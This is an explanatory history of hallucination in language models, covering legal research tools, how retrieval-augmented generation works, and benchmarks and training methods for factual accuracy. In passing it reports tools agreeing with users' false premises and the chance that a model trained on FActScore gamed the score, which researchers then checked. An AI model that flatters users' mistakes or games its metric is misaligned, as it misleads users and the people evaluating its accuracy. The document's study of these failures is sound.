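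*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, the conversation with the chatbot took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law firm McMillan observes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. The ruling still mattered to any business considering a customer-facing language model, because the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements just as for those on its web pages.

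### What buyers asked for

Other companies, like OpenAI, treated errors as a barrier to adoption. When Anthropic announced its Claude 2.1 model in November 2023, it told businesses that they could use it with greater trust because its rate of false statements had halved. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said in its marketing that a system that makes things up "doesn't work for the legal industry". Its rival LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters also paid $650 million for Casetext, a company that had built legal research tools on GPT-4 and promised that its assistant did not make up facts. These statements show what sellers thought customers wanted to hear, but none includes a figure for sales lost to errors.

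Customers' behaviour suggests that they wanted reliability but would buy without it. Before Westlaw released its AI research tool, the company asked lawyers whether to launch it with occasional errors or wait until it was perfect. Most wanted it immediately, according to *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024). Mike Dahn ran Westlaw's product management, so he had an interest in this answer, and he does not report how many lawyers the company asked. But by August 2024, customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to the tool.

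The lawyers in Dahn's account said they would never trust an AI answer without reading the cases it cited. They were therefore asking for answers that are easy to check, which is different from asking for fewer errors. This also weakens the reward for accuracy, since Dahn argues that even if only 1% of answers contained errors, lawyers would still have to check all of them. But checking takes time. *AI on Trial* (2024), Stanford HAI's summary of the Magesh study, reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without producing firm measures of its benefit, because reviewing the output made any gain in efficiency hard to measure. A vendor whose answers needed less checking would therefore have had a valuable product.

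### GPT-4, a better model without sources

One way to reduce errors was to build a better model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said in its technical report that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests. In the launch announcement, it gave the same improvement as 40%. The two figures are consistent if GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%. OpenAI had chosen questions designed to cause errors, so GPT-4 would probably have erred less often in ordinary use than on the tests, but outsiders could not inspect the questions or repeat the tests.

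The technical report also suggests that human-feedback training contributed to the improvement. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pretraining but much better after human-feedback training. Scale alone had again done little to make answers to those questions more truthful.

GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, yet OpenAI listed hallucination among the model's limitations. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) counts hallucination among the weaknesses that persisted in every generation of the family. GPT-4 alone also could not draw on a customer's own files or recent events, or show where an answer came from, but retrieval offered businesses a way to do all three.

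### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The usual name for giving a language model retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It comes from a 2020 paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, University College London and New York University. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and trained a system to fetch a few of them for each question. To calculate the probability of an answer, they added up its probability given each passage, weighted by how relevant that passage seemed:

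P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the system gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3. If the answer "1954" has a probability of 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The system answered 44.5% of a standard set of real search questions exactly right, compared with 34.5% for a much larger closed-book model. The researchers could also update its knowledge without retraining it, by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia.

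Most later products use a simpler method, which is to paste the retrieved passages into the prompt of a general-purpose model and tell it to answer from them. Suppose an airline builds a chatbot this way, and a customer asks, as Moffatt did, whether they can apply for a bereavement fare after their trip. The airline's policy doesn't allow this.

The airline first splits its web pages into passages, often of a few hundred words, because whole documents would be slow to search and expensive to process. One paragraph on a page explains the discount, and a later one excludes claims made after travel. If the software splits the page between them, the rule and its exception end up in different passages.

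An embedding model then converts each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. When the customer's question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the software compares the question's list *q* with each passage's list *d*, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For example, the passage on how to apply for the fare might score 0.84, an outdated policy page 0.81, the passage with the exclusion 0.72 and a page about baggage 0.35. This step can select the wrong text because its wording resembles the question. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis' tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real opinion by a different judge, *Luther v. Locke*, probably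 because the plaintiff's name and the repeated word "judge" resembled the question.

The search step keeps only the highest-scoring passages. If the airline's system keeps two, the exclusion never reaches the model. Many products add a keyword search, which is better at finding exact names and numbers, but neither kind of search has an expert's understanding of the question. When Magesh and colleagues asked for a definition of the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the LexisNexis tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

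Reranking can raise a passage that the first search ranked too low. The system fetches perhaps 50 candidates, and a second model reads each one together with the question and reorders them. This is slower than comparing embeddings but more precise, and here it should move the exclusion near the top. It could also promote the outdated page, which answers the question directly but wrongly. A relevant document may no longer be in force, which is a serious problem in law, where databases still contain decisions that courts have overruled.

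Next, the language model writes an answer from the surviving passages. Even with the right passages, it may misread them or use what it learned in training instead, such as another airline's more generous policy. Westlaw's tool made this kind of mistake with a case about *Second Life*, an online game. It wrote that the court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

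The last step attaches citations. The model can write a passage's number beside each claim, or a separate program can look for matching sources afterwards. Either method may link a claim to a page that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's system added citations in a second pass and left out cases that its database had flagged as no longer good law. In several answers, the system repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the error harder for readers to catch.

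These chances of failure compound. If splitting, searching, reranking, reading and citing each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five would succeed only 77% of the time. The system can still be more accurate than a model answering from memory, especially on obscure facts, and readers can find some of the errors by checking the citations.

### Search and citation as products

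Within months of ChatGPT's release, several companies were selling or giving away systems that drew answers from search. Perplexity, a start-up, launched a search engine in December 2022 that answered questions in prose with numbered links to its sources. Microsoft's Bing Chat followed in February 2023. OpenAI announced a browser for ChatGPT in March 2023 and cited its own WebGPT, DeepMind's GopherCite and search-using chatbots from Facebook and Google as motivation. OpenAI suspended the browser that July because it could display paywalled articles, restored it in September, and launched a full search product in October 2024.

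OpenAI's acknowledgement is good evidence that the earlier research influenced a product, but not that the product depended on any one project. OpenAI credited work from four companies, and Perplexity and Microsoft had already launched their own products.

Businesses bought tools that used language models to search private documents. Microsoft's Copilot for its Office programs searched a company's own emails and files, and went on general sale to large customers in November 2023 at $30 per user per month. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters connected models to their legal databases.

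Retrieval did not prevent embarrassing errors. In Microsoft's launch demonstration, Bing summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap and gave an operating margin of 5.9%, a number that appears nowhere in the report. The blogger Dmitri Brereton pointed this out about a week later. This was a failure of groundedness, because the system had the right document but its answer was not supported by it.

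In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, above search results in the United States. Within days, users were sharing an answer that recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place and another that advised eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock advice from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, so both answers were grounded in a source but false. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said that AI Overviews generally did not hallucinate in the way other language-model products did, and blamed misread queries, misread web pages and a lack of good information on some topics. She was using "hallucinate" in the narrow sense of making claims that no source supports.

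Public ridicule led Google to announce more than a dozen technical changes within two weeks, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on advice from forums. The errors had no documented financial cost comparable to that of the Bard episode. Google did not hold AI Overviews back until it was reliable, and by October had extended it to more than 100 countries.

### Testing the "hallucination-free" tools

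Legal research was a demanding test of retrieval. The vendors had large, well-organised databases and customers with a professional duty to be accurate. They made strong claims for their products but had published no test results. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 covered simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

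They put the questions to three products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, searches only guides written by the company's lawyers. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave a correct response without citations.

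| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

A second reviewer, working only from the written instructions, agreed with 85% of the ratings in a sample of 48. With 202 questions, the 17% figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so Westlaw's higher rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

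Westlaw's answers were the longest, which explains part of the gap between its hallucination rate and that of Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same chance of error per word, its rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%, by a rough calculation. On that estimate, length accounts for a little over half the gap.

Practical Law had a low hallucination rate because it gave incomplete answers to most of the questions. About 45% of its complete answers were hallucinated, close to Westlaw's 44% and roughly double the 21% for Lexis+ AI.

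All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered the same questions without any documents. This is the study's main evidence that retrieval helped. However, Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so that it would commit to claims and citations as the legal tools did, and this probably discouraged it from abstaining. Also, when they counted only direct responses, neither Westlaw nor Practical Law was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so part of those two products' advantage came from answering less often.

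The tools displayed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare each wrong answer with its sources and work out likely causes. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
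| Used a source that did not apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped LexisNexis most. Westlaw usually retrieved useful documents, but its model misread them, an error that better search would do little to prevent. Its answers sometimes gave the exact opposite of what a court had decided. One answer claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is legally impossible.

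### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Practical Law for work it was not designed to do. Daniel Ho, the study's senior researcher, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the right product, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). One of the first version's examples supported the company's complaint. Practical Law had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, and explained the dissent by her views on international copyright. A law firm's knowledge manager put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which corrected the mistake.

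Thomson Reuters then granted access to its main tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the one the company had reasonably called unsuitable. The company responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on questions customers actually asked, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. It suggested that the study had included types of question its users rarely or never submitted.

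Magesh and colleagues had already conceded that they chose difficult questions on purpose and were not estimating the error rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, and outsiders cannot check the 90% figure because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or answers. Even if the figure is right, one answer in ten was inaccurate, which would be about 150,000 answers over 1.5 million questions. Either number contradicts the vendors' claim to have avoided or eliminated hallucinations.

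Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly. He said the promise of hallucination-free linked citations meant that each link led to a real, validated document. Thomson Reuters had a similar defence, since Dahn was talking mainly about invented cases and statutes when he said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues answered that, on such a definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. They also thought a real but irrelevant citation could be more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer can expose a fake case by looking it up but must read a real one to learn that it does not support the claim.

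By August, Dahn had accepted much of this. He proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "errors", because customers would worry at least as much about a real case that was wrong for their question. He still thought the harm was small, arguing that lawyers easily spot a bad reference or a stray wrong sentence when they read the sources, and that answers that are wrong throughout are rare. His argument depends on lawyers checking the sources, which the lawyers in *Mata* had not done.

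LexisNexis had also upgraded its product in late April 2024, after the researchers tested it and before they published. Pfeifer said the upgrade addressed many of the problems they found. However large the improvement was, the study did not prompt it, so at least some of the engineering would have happened anyway. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns readers to treat the results with caution because they appear to describe old versions of the products. Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 with the same figures.

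The study had a clearer effect on what buyers could find out. Before university researchers measured the products' accuracy, the vendors had not published such a measurement, and lawyers choosing between the products had only slogans to go on. Afterwards, Thomson Reuters gave an accuracy figure, opened its main tool to outside testing and proposed a consortium to develop shared tests. LexisNexis advertised the results under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, claiming more than three times the accuracy of Practical Law, a Thomson Reuters product. The choice of that product flattered LexisNexis.

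### What retrieval fixed

Retrieval was best at stopping models from inventing sources. In 2026, Fan and colleagues asked models questions about research papers and tested separately whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported one of the four researchers. The table shows the share of claims that failed each test.

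| Model | Wrong or nonexistent reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references for both models, but it reduced unsupported claims by about two-thirds for Claude and less than one-third for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often could not open PDFs, the format of most research papers, and so cited papers whose details they had not read. Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to open.

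They also reused many of the Magesh study's legal questions, in longer conversations and with general-purpose models. Web search reduced Claude's rate of failed claims on legal questions from 44.8% to 33.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking did no better with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%), so access to the web could leave a strong model's error rate almost unchanged on hard legal questions. We can't tell from these rates whether the 2026 models were better than the 2024 products, because the rates count individual claims, while the Stanford researchers graded whole answers.

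## 2023 to 2024: tests of factual accuracy and methods for training it

The researchers who tested legal research tools in 2024 graded every answer by hand. A company training a language model can't do this, because it needs an error rate for each new version. In 2023 and 2024, universities and companies built tests that software could grade, usually by having one language model check another's answers. Software that can score thousands of answers for accuracy also lets a developer train a model towards the answers that score well.

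### Checking a biography claim by claim

Long answers are hard to grade because they mix truth and error. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements of one piece of information each, and checked every one against Wikipedia.

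Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give an example in which a model describes Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951. That description contains three claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ma was born in Paris | Supported |
| Ma was born in 1951 | Not supported (he was born in 1955) |
| Ma is a flutist | Not supported (he is a cellist) |

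The description scores 1/3, or 33%. A model's FActScore is the average of these fractions over all the biographies it agrees to write:

FActScore = average of (supported claims / all claims), over the prompts the model answers

If three of the four claims in the model's second biography were supported, the model's FActScore would be the average of 33% and 75%, which is 54%. A third request that the model declined would not affect the score.

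Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check biographies of 183 people this way, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

| System | Requests answered | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity, with web search | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT scored 80% on the people its likely training text mentions most often and 16% on those it mentions least. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the beginning. Perplexity's citations were little help in spotting its errors, because they appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

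The researchers then automated the checking with software that retrieved passages from Wikipedia and had a language model judge each claim against them. For each of the three systems, the best version of the software came within two percentage points of the human score. Scores can be this close even when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The best version also differed between systems, so someone testing a new model would not know in advance which one to trust.

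Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies automatically, a task that would have cost $26,000 by hand. GPT-4 and ChatGPT got similar scores, although GPT-4 declined fewer requests and made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. The extra information did not raise GPT-4's score because FActScore measures only the share of claims that are right. The team recommended reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside the score.

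The FActScore team came from the University of Washington, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the Allen Institute for AI and Meta. Their acknowledgements list the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the military research agency DARPA, an Allen Distinguished Award, gifts from the Allen Institute, and student fellowships from J.P. Morgan and Google, but no AI safety donor. Other researchers were using the test within four months of its release. In 2025, *OpenFActScore* offered an open-source version, and OpenAI used FActScore to report GPT-5's error rates.

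### Replacing Wikipedia with a search engine

Wikipedia covers famous people well but leaves out much of what users ask about. In March 2024, a team led by Jerry Wei at Google DeepMind published *Long-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, all designed to elicit long, detailed answers. The paper also introduced an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator).

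SAFE splits an answer into claims, as FActScore does. For each claim, a language model writes a Google query, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

Wei's team ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that FActScore's freelancers had already judged, and it agreed with them 72% of the time. The team examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. This was probably due in part to SAFE being able to search the whole web, while the freelancers had to rely on Wikipedia. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for a human check.

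An outside test by Fan and colleagues was less favourable to SAFE. Two postgraduates judged whether the source supported each of more than 120 claims about research papers. SAFE matched their agreed verdict 81.8% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. SAFE reads only search extracts, so it can mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page.

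LongFact also corrected FActScore's indifference to how much an answer says. Its main measure, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as an extension of a standard score called F1, combines precision with a form of recall based on the length people prefer. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, and a reader wants *K* supported ones, then:

precision *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall *R* = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

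F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose *K* is 64. A cautious answer with 16 supported claims and no errors has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so it scores 0.40. A fuller answer with 48 supported claims and 12 errors scores 0.77. The measure stops a model from scoring well by giving almost no information, but a developer who trained a model to maximise it would be accepting more errors in exchange for more information.

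By 2025, LongFact had become too easy for the best models. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5 family, which show an error rate of around 1% even without web access. The prompts ask about topics covered thoroughly on the web, so this result does not extend to obscure subjects.

### Short questions chosen to defeat GPT-4

OpenAI's SimpleQA avoids the difficulty of grading long answers by testing one fact at a time. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered each remaining question independently, and Wei and colleagues discarded it if the two human answers differed.

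As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4% of them. About half of the mismatches came from faulty questions, so the researchers estimated that around 3% of the questions in the test were flawed. In one case, reputable websites disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

A test that keeps only questions GPT-4 tends to miss will give GPT-4 a low score. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested Anthropic's models, which were not used to select the questions, and these models scored low too.

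| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it declined about a third of the questions. The results showed that companies differed in how their models handled abstention. They do not measure how often models err in everyday use, because the questions covered obscure subjects, such as engineering awards, that few users ask about.

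All eight authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper acknowledges no outside funding. Other groups soon adopted the design. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) appeared the same month, with results for more than 40 models. A year later, Google used a modified version of SimpleQA's grading scheme for a closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025).

SimpleQA soon stopped being useful for testing models that can search the web. Its question writers had to supply a web page supporting each answer, so a search engine has a good chance of finding the answer. GPT-4o with search scored 90%, and GPT-5-thinking's 95.1% left almost no room to improve, since about 3% of the questions are flawed. Without web access, models still scored low enough in 2025 for the test to compare how much factual knowledge they had stored.

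Google's closed-book test was also deliberately hard, because it included only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% and declined to answer 67.6% of the questions.

### Vectara's summary test

Groundedness, or whether an answer matches a source document, needs a different kind of test. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems to businesses, released one in 2023. In this test, a model is told to summarize each of about 1,000 short articles, with a median length of 217 words, using only the text provided. A small model called HHEM then flags summaries that contain unsupported material, and the share it flags is the hallucination rate.

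Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on the project at Vectara, write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the company built the test because its customers saw hallucination as a critical problem. Vectara uses the HHEM detector for a consistency score in its commercial product, according to its *HHEM 2.1*, and also sells a tool for correcting hallucinations. It therefore gains if buyers believe that hallucination is common and that HHEM detects it well, although it has no obvious reason to favour one model's maker over another.

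The test became a public ranking of more than 130 models, and developers used good results in their marketing. Intel's *Vectara*, a page on the company's website, promotes the performance of Intel's Neural-Chat-7B. This is direct evidence that a developer cared about its position, but it does not establish that Intel changed the model to rank higher.

By August 2025, the differences between the top models had become too small to mean much. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, a difference of about one summary per 1,000 articles.

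The detector is also too inaccurate to support such fine comparisons. Tamber and colleagues ran the open version of HHEM on four sets of summaries already labelled by people. Its balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%, averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries. GPT-4o did better but stayed below 78%. The team also tried giving the judging model other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people. On the hardest of the four sets, this raised the best balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%.

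Vectara replaced the articles in its test in late 2025, saying that models had clustered at the top of the ranking. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some of them long, and includes legal, medical and technical texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. GPT-5's rate rose at least sevenfold because the test changed, so figures from the old and new versions are not comparable.

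### FACTS Grounding

Google's test of groundedness covers a wider range of tasks. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Half of the requests are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. An answer fails if any of its claims lacks support in the document.

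A response also fails if it evades the request. A model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply that the company faced challenges, which is fully grounded but useless. Disqualifying such answers lowered scores by one to five percentage points.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three models from competing companies, act as judges. Jacovi and colleagues averaged their verdicts because models rated their own answers about 3% higher than those of other models. Each judge also passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that people had marked as ungrounded in a sample.

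Google's models took the first three places, led by an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 83.6%. GPT-4o scored 78.8% and o1-preview came last with 61.7%. Google's best models also scored higher than GPT-4o when GPT-4o was the judge, which reduces the suspicion that Google's own test favored them.

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The top score fell to 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new judges were stricter, which could explain the drop even if the models had not got worse. People had judged 79% of a set of 320 answers to be grounded. Cheng and colleagues' accuracy figures for each judge imply that the three old judges passed about 86% of those answers on average, and the two new ones about 70%. The first scores were therefore probably too high and the later ones too low.

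Google staff wrote both papers, and Google executives sponsored them. The choice of business documents suggests a commercial purpose. Anca Dragan, who led AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, was one of the second paper's sponsors, so the company's safety leadership supported it too.

### Asking the same question ten times

All these tests rely on a reference answer, a document or a search. A chatbot answering a new question may have none of them, so some researchers looked for warning signs in the model's behaviour. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model given the same instructions each time sometimes named the right variant of the protein KRAS and sometimes the wrong one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations.

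Their method, published in *Nature*, samples ten answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. Comparing the words would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A language model therefore checks whether each answer implies the other, and the software puts two answers in one group if the implication holds in both directions. It then calculates the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, across the groups:

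semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A developer can set a threshold above which the system declines to answer, warns the user or runs a search.

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and open models, comparing how well different measures separated right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time. Entropy based on exact wording scored 69%, and asking the model whether its own answer was true, a technique from Anthropic's 2022 work on what models know, scored 70%. Guessing would score 50%.

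The method misses errors that a model makes consistently, including most of those that TruthfulQA was built to expose. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten answers, so the entropy will be zero. The method can also raise false alarms, as when some answers gave the full date of a television launch and others gave only the year. Generating ten extra answers to every question also raises computing costs.

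Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford wrote that unreliable answers were preventing adoption in many fields, which is a commercial concern. They also presented the method as progress on scalable oversight, the safety problem of supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety gate for medical systems, but this does not show that hospitals or developers use it. An earlier version of the idea had a clearer influence on how researchers trained models.

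### Training on the more accurate answer

Tian and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of North Carolina, replaced the human preferences used in human-feedback training with an automatic estimate of accuracy. They had a small open model, Llama 1, write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored every biography with FActScore. They then compared all 45 pairs of biographies for each person, counting the one with the higher score as the better answer. They did the same for questions about 150 medical conditions.

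They then trained Llama models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*P*<sub>new</sub>(better) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(better)) − log(*P*<sub>new</sub>(worse) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(worse))])

*P*<sub>old</sub> is the probability that the model gave an answer before this training, and *P*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that it gives that answer now. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the model may change from its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

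A second version of the method did not use Wikipedia or any other reference text. The researchers turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and used the share of matching answers, a measure of the model's confidence, as the claim's score for training. They credited an earlier paper on semantic uncertainty by three of the Oxford researchers as an inspiration.

The table gives the results on people and conditions left out of training.

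| Version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Biographies: right and wrong claims per answer | Biographies: error rate | Medical: right and wrong claims per answer | Medical: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 19.0 and 6.4 | 25% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 36% |
| Trained with FActScore | 17.1 and 2.0 | 11% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 22% |
| Trained with the model's own confidence | 11.3 and 2.1 | 15% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 30% |

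Tian and colleagues report that a model trained with FActScore for two narrow tasks, writing biographies and answering medical questions, had error rates 58% and 40% lower, respectively, than Meta's general-purpose chat model. When they applied the same training to the chat model itself, its error rate fell by about a third on biographies and an eighth on medical questions. These smaller reductions are a better guide to what a company could have gained by adding this training to a finished product.

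The researchers used FActScore both as the training target and as the main measure of success, so the model might have learned to exploit flaws in the score. To test this, they hired people to check answers from the Llama 1 version. The share of biographical claims these checkers judged accurate rose from 58% to 85%, so most of the improvement was real. The retrained model's answers lost some style, since GPT-4 usually rated them as less conversational. The funding the researchers acknowledged came from a Knight-Hennessy graduate fellowship and a Stanford grant for generative AI and education.

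Meta pursued the same idea with the University of Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon University in FLAME (2024), which aimed to make a general assistant more factual while keeping it good at following instructions. The researchers identified two ways ordinary post-training encourages hallucination. Example answers written by people contain facts the model has never learned, and reward models tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers, which leave more room for error. FLAME therefore used the model's own answers as examples for factual requests and added a reward for accuracy.

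*FactAlign* (2024) combined earlier tools, evaluating its factuality training with LongFact, SAFE's procedure and FActScore. To save money, the researchers replaced Google searches with Wikipedia searches, and their counts of supported claims still correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's. The universities and Google DeepMind had made accuracy cheap to measure, so other groups could try training methods without paying for human checks.

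### Facts the model had never learned

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google Research more directly tested FLAME's first point, that training on unfamiliar facts can cause hallucination, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They identified which facts a model could already recall, then trained copies of it on closed-book questions and answers, varying the share of examples that contained facts it could not recall.

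The model learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers about facts it had known before. A plausible explanation is that such examples teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the facts. Because the unfamiliar examples take longer to learn, stopping training early avoids much of the damage.

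This finding suggests that extra training on correct answers could make a model less reliable if it has not already learned the facts in them. A company could run into this problem if it responded to complaints about wrong answers by paying experts to write thousands of correct ones for training. Adding the facts during pretraining or supplying them through retrieval avoids this problem.

However, models also hallucinate when they have the relevant knowledge, and more facts would not help with those errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose which of two similar scientists fitted a description that contained one decisive fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and models made many of the errors even when they correctly answered questions about the relevant facts. Similarly, when a person who wants to use a car wash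 50 metres away asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking, although they presumably know that a car wash requires a car.

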